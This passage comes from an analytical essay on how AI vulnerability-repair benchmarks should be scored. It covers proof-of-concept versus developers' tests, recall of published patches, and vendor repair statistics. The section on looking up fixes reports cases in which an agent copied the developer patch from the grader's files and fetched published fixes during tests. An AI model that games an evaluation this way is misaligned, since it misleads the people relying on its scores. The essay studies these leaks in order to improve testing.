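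Showing an agent the PoC can widen the gap between its PoC rate and its developer's-test rate. On the 62 Go bugs, where each PoC is a short readable program, giving Sonnet 4.0 the PoC raised its PoC rate from 69.4% to 95.2% but its developer's-test rate only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

### Agreement with the maintainers

Developers' tests measure whether a patch agrees with one project's maintainers, and a model could reach that agreement through recall as well as through understanding. A model that remembers how PHP's developers fixed `range()` would pass their test without working out what the function should accept. Such knowledge can help, as when GPT-5.2 used the real project's `edit_only` parameter, which the hidden tests required.

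Le, Shi and Xing reply that a model that mostly recited upstream fixes would do well on the developers' tests, so recall cannot explain the gap between the two rates. This is a good argument about the failures. They included a bug only if the developers' own patch passed every test, so the 33 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC but failed the developers' tests cannot be faithful copies. This doesn't rule out recall on the 68 bugs where Opus 4.7 passed. Opus 4.7 was probably also trained on more recent data than Sonnet 4.5, so some of its improvement could come from having seen more of the fixes.

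Developers' tests can also fail a valid patch. Wu and colleagues' audit of patch-correctness studies describes a project that used reference patches to write stronger tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The project's researchers found that the new tests for 53 tasks depended on particular behavior of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests. In another study in the audit, people inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

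The way a test is installed can cause a false failure. An agent correctly repaired a flaw in Fiber, a Go web framework, and added its own test to the same file that the developers' test changes. The evaluation therefore could not insert the developers' test and recorded the repair as failed. Le, Shi and Xing now restore such files before testing.

The PHP test is fair because PHP's manual describes what `range()` accepts, so an engineer could learn the expected behavior without knowing the maintainers' private preferences. A test that required the developers' exact error message would be unfair because it would favor a model that had memorized the patch.

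CWE-bench applies this distinction to all its tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues require that an agent be able to infer every graded behavior from the task's instructions, and that the tests check what the program does, not how the repair is written. When reviewers found a test that assumed the structure of the reference patch, the researchers replaced it. The published patch fails these tests, so remembering it does not earn a pass, but a correct repair written differently should still pass.

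### What a repair needs beyond the idiom

A fix idiom supplies the kind of edit, but the person or model making the repair still has to find the root cause, choose the right limit and preserve the behavior that valid users rely on. The mruby repair only requires changing one number in the right function. An engineer can derive the correct limit of 13 from the calling rules, since 13 ordinary arguments plus a keyword argument and an assigned value make 15. A model could therefore make the same correction without having seen the patch.

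Helping a model locate the root cause seems to produce better patches even when automated checks show no difference. Wang and colleagues built an agent called Kumushi that mutates the PoC for up to 12 hours to find many different crashing inputs, records which functions run before each crash, and gives the model the 20 most relevant ones. On 178 C and C++ flaws, Kumushi and Codex were statistically indistinguishable on the PoC, the projects' tests and further crashing inputs from a fuzzer. Experts then compared the two patches for each of the 144 flaws on which both tools had passed, without knowing which tool wrote which. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39 (p = 0.0065), and judged the rest equal. The researchers were evaluating their own tool, and the preferred patches may still be incomplete.

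The other two requirements depend on knowing the program's own rules, and results on CWE-bench are consistent with this. The best agent passed 79.5% of attempts on flaws in cryptography and secret handling, where a repair often replaces a weak setting with a standard one. The best agent passed 59.8% on flaws in authentication and login sessions, where the correct behavior depends more on what each program is meant to allow. Each group has fewer than 30 tasks. The agents also had to find the flaws, so part of the gap could exist because some flaws are easier to spot.

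## Which knowledge counts for which claim

A repair score is useful only if it predicts how well a model will fix flaws in someone's software. Some of those flaws will be new, some will have had a published fix for years, and others will be copies of flaws from elsewhere. There are three plausible positions on what a model may know beforehand if its score is to support that prediction.

### Three positions

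On the strict view, any use of training knowledge about the tested flaw inflates the score. Tests on old flaws are meant to predict how well a model would repair new ones, which have no published fix, so a success that depends on a published fix is not evidence of that ability. Shen and colleagues reason similarly when they warn that tests on known flaws may measure how well a model retrieves what it memorized.

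Defenders repair new flaws, but they also repair old ones in copied code and old releases, where a recalled patch can help. Even when a score is meant to measure how well a model repairs new flaws, knowing a patch raises it only where the model would otherwise have failed. If a model repeats the published patch on 30 of 100 flaws and would have repaired 20 of those anyway, its score is 10 points too high. Models also learn general fix patterns from published patches, and a model that had never seen any would know less about length checks than an ordinary engineer.

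Security engineers learn standard fixes from textbooks, advisories and other people's patches, and employers pay them for that knowledge. The idiom view holds that if applying a known fix to unfamiliar code is a skill in people, it is the same skill in models. On this view, a test that penalizes it rewards originality that security repair seldom needs.

The comparison with people justifies a model's use of idioms but not its recall of patches. An engineer who has read a thousand patches has usually not memorized the one for the bug at hand, but a model may have. When a model repairs a public flaw by adding a null check, we cannot tell under the idiom view whether it recalled the patch or applied a general pattern. The view also depends on skill transferring between projects as it does in people. In the comparison by Dozono and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a much smaller share of the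 flaws in private code than in public code.

On the claim-based view, knowledge counts if the model would have it when doing the work the score is meant to predict. A recalled patch therefore undermines a claim that the model can fix new flaws, but not a claim that it can fix old ones.

This view is easy to abuse. A company can run a test and then choose a claim that fits the score. People also repeat scores without the test conditions, and few who hear that an agent repaired 97.3% of a set of flaws will ask whether the fixes were public. Testers can limit the abuse by stating the claim, and the information the agent will have, before the run. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing recommend something close to this, asking testers to publish the prompt and the list of tools, and to report results with and without each kind of help. On their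 25 C and C++ bugs, telling Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the project raised the share of patches that stopped the PoC from 72% to 92%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%.

With that safeguard, the claim-based view is the most defensible of the three. The strict view is right about newly found flaws and the idiom view is right about hardening, but neither fits the work on copies and old releases.

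### A newly found flaw with no published patch

For a new flaw, there is no developer patch to recall, so a score that includes recalled patches overstates what a model can do. Idioms remain useful to varying degrees. Among the flaws that Claude models found in open-source projects, Anthropic (2026) lists these:

- OpenSC, a smart-card toolkit, copied data of unchecked length into a 32-byte buffer. A standard length check would probably be enough.
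- NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library, allowed for 22 protocol extensions when there could be 23. As in tpm2-tss, the likely repair is to raise the limit, since a check would reject a valid message.
- DHIS2, a health-data platform, put a column name into a database query without quoting it, which a parameterized query cannot fix.
- LibreOffice already had a bounds check, but it compared against twice the size of the array. The idiom was present and its value was wrong.

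The repairs suggested here are inferred from one-line descriptions. Still, as with the historical flaws, the idiom determines the kind of edit, and the remaining details depend on the program.

Recall can mislead a model when a new flaw looks like an old one. When Kong, Xie and Liu altered bugs so that the original fixes should no longer apply, older models often wrote those fixes anyway. A flaw that is new to its finder may already have a published patch. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that developers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's public records before Anthropic reported them. If a model repaired one of those flaws, that would be weaker evidence that it had not recalled the patch.

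### Patches that maintainers accepted

The developers of these systems are the main source of figures on real repairs, and they have an interest in good results. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, report that Google DeepMind's repair agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. One flaw looked like a buffer overflow in the crash report, but CodeMender traced it to a mistake in how the program kept track of nested XML elements. The agent missed this tracing step in mruby.

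Popa and Flynn report 72 accepted fixes but not how many patches maintainers rejected or the system discarded before anyone saw them, so the agent may have needed 80 attempts or 800. Human researchers also reviewed every patch before submission. The total does not separate repairs of newly found flaws from changes that hardened code in advance.

Google has since connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. The agent now writes patches for new memory errors in C and C++ programs, according to Kilian and Ingram (2026) in *From Finding to Fixing*. Each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functionality tests, and a Google engineer also reviews it during the trial period. Google sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram don't report acceptance rates, which would be valuable evidence because the fuzzer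 has only just found each flaw.

Anthropic's numbers are larger but less informative about repair. Its Project Glasswing uses the Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in widely used software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the low number partly to the 90 days maintainers get before publication, partly to fixes it had failed to notice, and partly to overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly.

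By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12%. The 629 include every fix a maintainer released, whoever wrote it, so 12% is not an acceptance rate for AI-written patches. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, reports include a candidate patch when its tools produce one, so Claude may have written some of the fixes. Maintainers may also have ignored good candidate patches and written their own.

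An outside analysis, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found a lower count of 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It also found that the developers of curl, a file-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The two fix counts may differ because they cover different records, but under either count most of the reported flaws remained unpatched.

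Companies that repair their own code move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The customers accepted these patches by applying them to their own products, but this figure also omits the number of proposals they rejected.

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes how the company scanned open-source projects and passed serious findings to maintainers, who had complained about too many low-quality reports. This evidence supports claims about finding flaws but not claims about repairing them.

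The security firm Trail of Bits publishes figures closer to an acceptance rate. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) announced 37 merged patches from its work with open-source maintainers, along with new tests and security tools. The firm now lists 679 patches written, of which maintainers have merged 472 (70%) and 207 are still open. That accounts for all 679, so none are listed as rejected. Either maintainers have rejected none, or rejected patches stay open or are dropped from the count. The firm's engineers take part in the work, so the 70% is a result for people and AI tools together.

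A merged patch can also be wrong. The maintainers of plexus-utils merged their own incomplete path check in 2016 and replaced it nine years later.

CWE-bench gives the success rate missing from these figures, although its flaws are planted. Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least one of its four attempts on 198 of the 250 tasks, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that it passed all four on only 132. The second number is a better guide to unsupervised work, because a defender has no hidden tests for picking the good patch out of four. The same problem limits the benefit of combining agents. Together, the three leading agents solved 226 tasks, but someone would have to know which agent was right each time.

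### Looking up the fix

An agent that can search the web or a project's history can find a published fix without having memorized it. Le, Shi and Xing describe three runs in which Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the answer during the task.

In xz, a Go package for compressed files, an attacker could make a function read input without limit. The agent's first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the published patch. The agent then wrote a repair and explained that it followed a fix in Go's standard library. The repair passed both the PoC and the developers' test.

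The bug description for bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous HTML, mentioned that an earlier problem, issue #56, had returned. The agent searched the repository's history for that number, found a commit that made the same change as the later developer patch, and copied it almost line for line. Le, Shi and Xing write that a developer "would do exactly the same thing".

The last case was a PHP bug. The testers had given the agent access to a directory that held the grader's files, including the developer patch, and the agent's edits were identical to that patch.

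The xz search would be good practice at work, where a maintainer who ignored a published fix would be careless, but it is a leak in a test that is supposed to predict repairs of new flaws. Using the grader's files is a leak whatever the test is supposed to show, because maintainers have no such files at work.

The bluemonday case is less clear. The agent reported using "the fix pattern used before", which suggests that the commit came from the earlier repair. If so, a maintainer would also have had it when the new bug report arrived. Only commits made after the vulnerable version reveal an answer that a real defender could not have had. Le, Shi and Xing normally delete the whole history, which is simple and safe but also removes legitimate information. For a claim about new flaws, cutting off the history at the vulnerable version would be fairer.

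Leaks of this kind may affect many published scores. Le, Shi and Xing surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that six leave the full history in place, so an agent may be able to find the fix with one command. SEC-bench is one of the six, and its containers also allow outgoing network connections. Unless Shen and colleagues blocked access to both the history and the network in their study of SEC-bench, the agents may have looked up the fixes. This is another possible reason why agents' patches resembled the developers' more often than did patches from models that saw only the local code.

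Recalling a patch adds little when the model can look it up. A search returns the exact text of the latest fix, even if it was published after the training cutoff, and a link that a reviewer can check. A recalled patch has no source and may be out of date or slightly wrong.

### The same flaw in a fork or in copied code

When another project has copied a vulnerable function, the published patch is the natural starting point. Recall mainly helps the model recognize the flaw. A copied function often has no label identifying its source, so a search by project name can miss it, but a model that remembers the vulnerable original may notice the resemblance and can then look up the fix.

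A remembered patch misleads when the copy has changed. Suppose a fork of OpenSSL removes a heartbeat message's type and length fields, three bytes in all, before it records how long the message is:

```c
/* OpenSSL's check: length includes the three bytes */
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > length) return 0;

/* the check this fork needs: they are already gone */
if (payload + 16 > length) return 0;
```

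With OpenSSL's check, the fork would stop the attack, but it would also discard every ordinary heartbeat with the usual 16 bytes of padding. This patch would pass a test that runs only the PoC.

The xz run is only one case, but it resembles this job because the agent adapted a fix from Go's standard library to a separate package, and the result passed the package developers' test. PATCHBENCH is broader and also requires agents to repair known flaws in changed code, but it does not give them the published patch, so its results describe a harder version of the job. A direct test would supply the upstream patch and check how the fork behaves.

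### Moving a patch to an old version

Many organizations run releases that the main project has moved past. Maintainers of these releases adapt the upstream patch to the old code, which is called backporting. Recalling the patch is useless here because the engineer already has it. The task is to handle the differences between the two versions. For instance, the one-line tcpdump patch calls the project's own macro for bounds checks, so in a release without that macro, someone would have to write out the check. The old version may also lack the flaw, in which case it needs no patch.

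Knowledge of the project can make a patch worse. A model that has learned the current code well may call functions that are missing from the old release or that behaved differently in it, and the compiler will catch only the missing ones. The model may also recall a superseded fix. For example, the 2016 check in plexus-utils had nine years to spread through forks and datasets before the 2025 correction, so a model could easily have learned the check better than the correction.

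Backporting is awkward to test because projects often publish their own backports, and a model may have trained on them. Testers could use releases that the project no longer maintained, but they would have to write the reference patches themselves. PATCHBENCH moves flaws in the other direction, from old code into newer versions, so it provides only indirect evidence about backporting.

### Hardening a codebase with a known pattern

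Sometimes the task is to apply one safe pattern everywhere before anyone finds a flaw. The idiom view is right about this task, and a tester could name the pattern in the prompt, since the model still has to find every place that needs it and keep the program working. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the example of a file server in which several functions build file paths from user input. An attacker needs only one unsafe function, so the defender has to repair them all without disabling downloads.

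Popa and Flynn describe a job of this kind on libwebp, an image library. CodeMender added annotations that let the compiler insert bounds checks automatically. When the compiler reported an error, the agent corrected its annotations, and a second model compared the old and new code to catch changes in behavior. Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have made it impossible to exploit a 2023 libwebp flaw that attackers used against iPhones. That is plausible for attacks that run the attacker's code, but an attacker might still be able to crash the program, because it normally stops when a bounds check fails.

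Recalling any single patch would have contributed little to this work, but fix patterns learned from older patches can mislead a model. For example, a model asked to remove injection flaws could escape special characters throughout a codebase, as many old patches did, although OWASP now recommends parameterized queries.

Other hardening has no established pattern to apply. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for code and settings that exposed 25 open-source projects unnecessarily. In one project, a setting required every client to present a certificate, but another setting, meant only to delay that check, switched it off. The conflict had gone unnoticed for 21 years, and finding it required working out how the program's options interact. A different mistake turned up independently in four projects, where a rule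 that blocked clients by hostname let them in if the server was not looking up hostnames. Checking for that mistake could become a standard part of later audits. The 493 results do not show whether Claude could repair what it found.

### Matching the test to the claim

The knowledge a model may use and the test it must pass both depend on the job. The table adds two claims that go beyond the four jobs: that a model works equally well on private code, and that it can repair a flaw no standard remedy fits.

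| Claim | Knowledge allowed | Test that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model repairs newly found flaws | Fix idioms, the project's code and documentation, and its history up to the vulnerable version | Planted flaws, or flaws fixed after the training cutoff, with no web access and with checks on many inputs |
| It repairs known flaws in forks and copies | All of the above, plus the upstream patch and advisories, whether recalled or looked up | Copies that have changed enough for the upstream patch to fail unless the model adapts it, with tests of the copy's normal behavior |
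| It moves patches to old versions | The upstream patch, supplied with the task, but not the project's own backport | Old releases with no published backport, including some that never had the flaw |
| It hardens a codebase with a safe pattern | The pattern, which the task may name | A codebase where the testers know every place that needs the pattern, scored on the share repaired and on preserved behavior |
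| It works as well on private code as on public code | Fix idioms, and whatever the model can read in the project during the task | Matched sets of public and private flaws, with the same kinds of repair in each |
| It works out repairs that no idiom supplies | General programming knowledge and the project's own rules | New flaws like the one in mruby, where the repair depends on how parts of the program interact |
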